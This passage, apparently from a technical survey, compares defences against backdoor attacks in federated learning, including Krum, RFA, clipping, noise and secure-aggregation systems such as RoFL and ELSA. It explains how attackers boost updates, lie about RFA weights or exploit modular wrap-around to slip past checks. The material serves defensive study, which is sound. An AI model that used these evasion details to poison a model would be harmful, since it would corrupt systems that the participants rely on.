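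Excluding unusual sites can also hurt the others. Federated training raised the detection rate for password attacks to 61%, from 38% for a model that one site trained alone. Such gains came mainly from attacks that a single site rarely sees, and the sites that a strict rule excludes are often the ones with examples of them.

The best-known fairness results in this field concern Krum. Wang and colleagues found that Krum rejected every honest client with correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and that Multi-Krum accepted such clients only when several took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra photographs of planes from WOW, another airline, while the rest had similar data. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the final model recognised WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model treated clients more equally but contained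 the backdoor.

RFA should do less harm than Krum in such cases, because it lowers the weight of a distant client without discarding its update, but the example with seven and three shows that this is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues did not measure each client's accuracy under RFA or clipping, and Dao and colleagues report only the average. The 5.9 points that RFA lost on handwriting could therefore be a small loss for every writer or a large one for a few.

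The evidence is more direct for noise. Wang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the aggregated CIFAR-10 model and measured its accuracy on all test images, on ordinary planes and on correctly labelled Southwest planes. The noise defended against the backdoor but lowered all three accuracies, and at higher levels accuracy on the Southwest planes fell the most. The repair explanation predicts this larger drop, because only a few clients hold the examples needed to restore what the noise damages, which makes a rare skill learned from honest clients about as fragile as a backdoor.

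### Averaging in groups before taking the median

Bucketing reduces the median's bias by averaging clients' vectors in small random groups before applying a robust rule. In the example, suppose the server puts the ten clients into five random pairs, averages each pair and takes the median of the five results. With probability 2/3, the three clients at 10 all land in different pairs, so the pair averages are 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the median is 5. Otherwise, two of them share a pair, so the averages are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the median is 0. The result jumps between 0 and 5, but over many rounds it averages 3.33, close to the true mean of 3. A server learning rate below 1 would smooth out the jumps.

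Pillutla and colleagues mention a similar scheme for RFA, but for a different purpose. Their convergence bound for clients with identical data does not improve when more clients take part in a round. Averaging the clients' updates in groups first does improve the bound, but requires more clients per round.

Grouping also gives each attacker more influence, because one malicious vector corrupts the average of its whole group. The median of ten separate vectors can withstand four attackers. If the vectors are averaged in five pairs, three attackers in different pairs control most of the averages, so the median is guaranteed to withstand only two. Larger groups reduce that number further and bring the result closer to the mean, and a single group of ten is the same as plain averaging.

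## Using the defences when the server cannot see individual updates

So far, we have assumed that the server can read every client's update. Many federated systems prevent this because an update reveals a good deal about the client's data. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an oilfield network and tried to infer each site's mix of traffic from its unencrypted updates. The site's most over-represented class was among their top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

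### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Clients usually hide their updates with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so totals wrap round at 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the three secrets are 40, 83 and 21, the clients might send 28, 88 and 98. Each number looks random on its own, but they add up to 214, which wraps round to 14, the true sum. Real clients mask every parameter this way. They also exchange enough information for the server to remove the leftover masks of any client that drops out.

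Plain averaging needs only the sum of the updates, but clipping needs the length of each update and RFA needs each update's distance from the current estimate. In the ten-client example, the boosted update and the nine honest ones add up to a vector of length 10 in the backdoor direction. Ten honest updates of length 1 in that direction would give the same sum, so a server that sees only the sum could not tell the two cases apart.

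### How RFA works with averages alone

Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA so that the server never needs to know an individual client's distance from the current estimate. RFA requires only a secure average, a protocol that computes $\sum_k \beta_k x_k / \sum_k \beta_k$ without revealing any client's vector $x_k$ or weight $\beta_k$ to the server or other clients. In each Weiszfeld pass, the server sends its current estimate to every client in the round, each client computes its own weight, and the secure average combines the weighted models into the next estimate. Three passes use three secure averages, so they require three times the communication of a single average. The server can reuse an existing secure-averaging system, which is much easier than building a new cryptographic protocol for the median.

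The difficulty is that the clients now do part of the server's job. The method requires every client, including a corrupted one, to compute its weight correctly and to keep its model fixed from one pass to the next. Pillutla and colleagues set out which kinds of corruption this allows:

| Corruption | What the corrupted client can do | Covered by RFA |
|---|---|---|
| Not adversarial | Nothing deliberate (for example, its hardware is faulty) | Yes |
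| Static data poisoning | Replace its data before training starts | Yes |
| Adaptive data poisoning | Change its data in response to the current model | Yes |
| Update poisoning | Run any code in place of local training | Yes |
| Byzantine | Run any code during local training and aggregation | No |

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* states that robustness in the Byzantine case is provably impossible for any rule built from a finite number of secure averages. In RFA, a client can lie about its distance from the estimate to gain weight. In the four-client example worked by hand earlier, the honest weights in the third pass are between 0.06 and 0.08, but with $\nu$ at 0.000001 the formula allows a weight of up to 250,000. A client that falsely claimed to be close enough to get that weight would determine almost all of the average, and the server could not see the claim.

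This is a serious gap in a defence against model replacement, because an attacker who can boost an update controls what the client sends and usually also controls the code that computes the weight. RFA does cover an attacker who can only poison data, but the resulting updates are of ordinary length, and the geometric median does little against them. Under secure aggregation, RFA therefore protects mainly against malfunctions and against attackers who can tamper with training but not with aggregation.

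Secure enclaves could close the gap, as Pillutla and colleagues note. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a known program, shields it from the machine's owner and can prove to others which program is running. An enclave on each client could hold the model fixed and compute the weight. The attacker could still give the enclave any model at the start, but that is update poisoning, which RFA covers. Alternatively, an enclave on the server could decrypt the updates and run either defence on them without revealing them to the operator. Both designs require trust in the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the enclave.

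### Proving that an update is short enough

Clipping is simpler if clients can be trusted to clip their own updates before masking them. It then adds almost no computation and needs only one secure sum. But Lycklama and colleagues point out that a malicious client will not regulate itself. In the ten-client example, an attacker who skips clipping still moves the model the full distance of 1. The server therefore has to verify the length of each update without seeing it.

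RoFL uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check clients' updates without revealing them to the server. A commitment fixes a number so that the client cannot change it later and the server cannot read it. The server can still add up many committed numbers without reading them individually. A zero-knowledge range proof shows the server that a committed number lies within a given range, without revealing anything else about it.

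To prove that an update's Euclidean length is less than $M$, the client commits to each parameter and its square, then proves that each square is correct and that the squares add up to less than $M^2$. It also has to prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic is modular and the square of a large parameter could wrap around to a small number. Modulo 100, for example, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0 and adds nothing to the computed length.

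The server discards any update whose proof fails. Honest clients clip their updates first, so their proofs pass. This combines the advantages of clipping and rejection, because unusual honest clients still contribute, while the server discards the whole update from any client that refuses to clip.

The server can also set the threshold without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues calculate their median-based bound from the update lengths that clients report. They do not verify these reports, because a minority of dishonest clients cannot control a median, and they consider the loss of privacy marginal. In the method of Andrew and colleagues, each client reports only one bit. This reveals even less, because the server needs only the total of these bits, which secure aggregation can supply.

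### What the proofs cost and what they buy

The proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update of 262,000 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds on a powerful cloud machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client, and each client sent 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update.

Lycklama and colleagues reduced the overhead of the proofs in two ways. One is to train the model in a smaller random subspace, so there are fewer numbers to prove anything about. On a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters, this cut the time for a round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208 and lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. Secure aggregation without proofs took 21 seconds.

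Another option is to check a random sample of parameters, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 out of 262,000 would miss them less than once in 100 million attempts. This works only for a limit on each parameter, not for a limit on the update's Euclidean length, because a client could use a single unchecked parameter to exploit the wrap-around loophole. Limiting each parameter is a poor substitute for norm-difference clipping. To guarantee a length of at most 5, the server would have to limit each of the 262,000 parameters to about 0.01, which could distort honest updates that change a few parameters a lot.

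Their experiments on the bounds show the same pattern as the earlier tests. Without a bound, one boosted update inserted a backdoor in a single round. Bounds of 4 on handwritten digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped it, even when the attacker adapted to the bound. With the bound at 1.5 times the median and an attacker in every round, a backdoor on common inputs stayed below 10% accuracy throughout training. A backdoor on rare inputs reached 50%, but this took 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Adding a pixel pattern to common inputs made them vulnerable too, which helps explain why clipping did so little against the artificial triggers in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues.

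The bound was also less effective when there were more attackers. On the digits, the backdoor on common inputs almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of a round, but worked more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. Lycklama and colleagues still think the bound is worthwhile for large fleets of devices. An attacker is likely to be selected once, but would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected consistently.

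Another weakness of RoFL is that a malicious client can hold up training. Ordinary secure aggregation guarantees privacy but not a correct sum, because a client that uses inconsistent masks can corrupt the result. RoFL detects this but then has to abandon the round and start again with other clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes this problem with a protocol that still produces a sum when malicious clients misbehave. It needs three exchanges between the server and the clients, compared with six for RoFL, and can include the same kind of length check. Its guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and that only a limited share of clients is malicious, at most 5% in the experiments.

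A client could in principle prove that it had computed its RFA weight correctly, since a commitment would fix its model and RoFL's proof system accepts general statements. But every pass would need a new proof, and Lycklama and colleagues warn that their optimisations may not carry over to statements other than length bounds.

### Splitting the updates between two servers

With a second server, the length check takes much less work. Each client splits every number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. For example, modulo 100, it could split 7 into 63 and 44. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. Each server can add up the shares it receives from all the clients before the two servers combine their totals. They can also compute an update's length together, although squaring a hidden number requires them to exchange messages and use specially related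 random numbers.

Generating those random numbers is normally the slowest part. In *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, the clients supply them instead, and the servers check that the numbers are valid. The servers learn only whether each update is within the bound, and drop those that are not. As in RoFL, honest clients clip their updates first.

For the 273,000-parameter network with 48 clients, ELSA took 7.3 seconds per round. Rathee and colleagues compare this with 2,229 seconds for RoFL, 305 times as long. They took RoFL's time from its published results because they could not run its code, and the figure matches RoFL without compression. With compression, RoFL adds about 187 seconds to a round, about 26 times ELSA's time, but loses some accuracy.

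The protection depends on the servers not colluding. If one server is malicious and the other honest, the updates stay private, but the sum and the length check may be wrong. Finding a second, independent operator is also hard. Ma and colleagues describe the single server as the de facto standard in industry, and Lycklama and colleagues report from talks with companies that organisations have struggled to set up a second one. Rathee and colleagues point to working examples of the two-server arrangement outside federated learning, including Firefox telemetry and analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications.

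PVBRF-ID, the oilfield system, also uses two servers, which learn only whether each update passes their acceptance tests. Each site can use published commitments to confirm that the total includes its accepted update, but not that the acceptance decisions were correct. Sites do not clip their updates before the tests, so a tight length limit excluded many sites with unusual traffic. Under that limit, a rejection was also a sign that a site's traffic might be unusual. The looser limit that Aljumaily and colleagues chose largely avoided this.

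PVBRF-ID is less complete than its description suggests. Aljumaily and colleagues implemented the secret sharing, the calculations behind the two tests, the commitments and the audit. They only simulated four other parts:

- the final comparison that produces the accept bit
- the range proofs on individual parameters
- the generation of the related random numbers, which a trusted dealer supplies
- the clipping and noise inside the hidden sum

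The earlier results for clipping in this system therefore show only what the rule would do, without demonstrating a working private version. The commitments also use a 512-bit group, which is too small to be secure. The system needed 19 times as much communication as FedAvg, or about 27 times as much when the estimated communication for private clipping is included.

### The options compared

The next table gives figures for the 273,000-parameter network where available. The RFA figure is an estimate, calculated as three times the figure for one secure sum. The PVBRF-ID figure comes from a model with only 2,319 parameters.

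| Method | What clients must do honestly | Servers | Data per client per round | Time added per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients clip their own updates | Clip | 1 | 2.6 MB | Almost none |
| RFA, three passes | Compute weights, keep the model fixed | 1 | About 8 MB | Two more secure averages |
| RoFL | Nothing that affects the bound | 1 | 80 MB | 2,229 s |
| RoFL with compression | Nothing that affects the bound | 1 | 12 MB | 187 s |
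| ELSA | Nothing that affects the bound | 2 | 44 MB | 7 s |
| PVBRF-ID | Nothing that affects the bound | 2 | 8 times a plain upload | No realistic measurement |

The two low-overhead methods rely on the attacker's own software to carry out the defence. The methods that verify the length of each update mostly require either a second server or much more computation. All of these systems have been tested on small models. The overhead of RoFL's proofs grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so RoFL would be impractical for a large language model without heavy compression.

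### Available software

TensorFlow Federated, Google's open-source framework, includes a robust aggregator that clips updates, in TensorFlow's words, "for robustness to outliers". It sets the threshold by the method of Andrew and colleagues, without adding noise. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* recommends setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of update lengths, which leaves about four-fifths of updates unchanged. The framework can also effectively reject an update that contains extremely large values by replacing it with zeros.

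Clipping can also be combined with secure aggregation, as in TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator*, where the server cannot see updates until enough of them have been added together. However, each client clips its own update and does not prove to the server that it has done so. The documented robustness covers outliers and corrupted data, but not clients that tamper with the software.

RFA is harder to find in maintained software. Pillutla and colleagues released their own code and added an implementation to TensorFlow Federated's research directory in 2019, but the techniques recommended in the framework's tutorial do not include the geometric median. The framework now changes slowly. Enterprise DNA, a software directory, lists a September 2024 version as the latest release, although developers were still changing the code in late 2026.

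Flower, another open-source framework, provides two secure aggregation protocols, SecAgg and SecAgg+. According to Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, the server can decrypt only the aggregated update. Li and Beutel (2022) designed their Flower implementation for participants who follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. This protects clients from a curious server but does not stop a malicious client from attacking the model.

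Google is also developing the enclave approach. Google Research's *Parfait* describes open-source code for confidential federated computations on trusted hardware. The code uses TensorFlow Federated's differential privacy components, which clip updates before adding noise. If the clipping runs inside a server-side enclave, a client cannot skip it, and the server needs neither range proofs nor a second operator.
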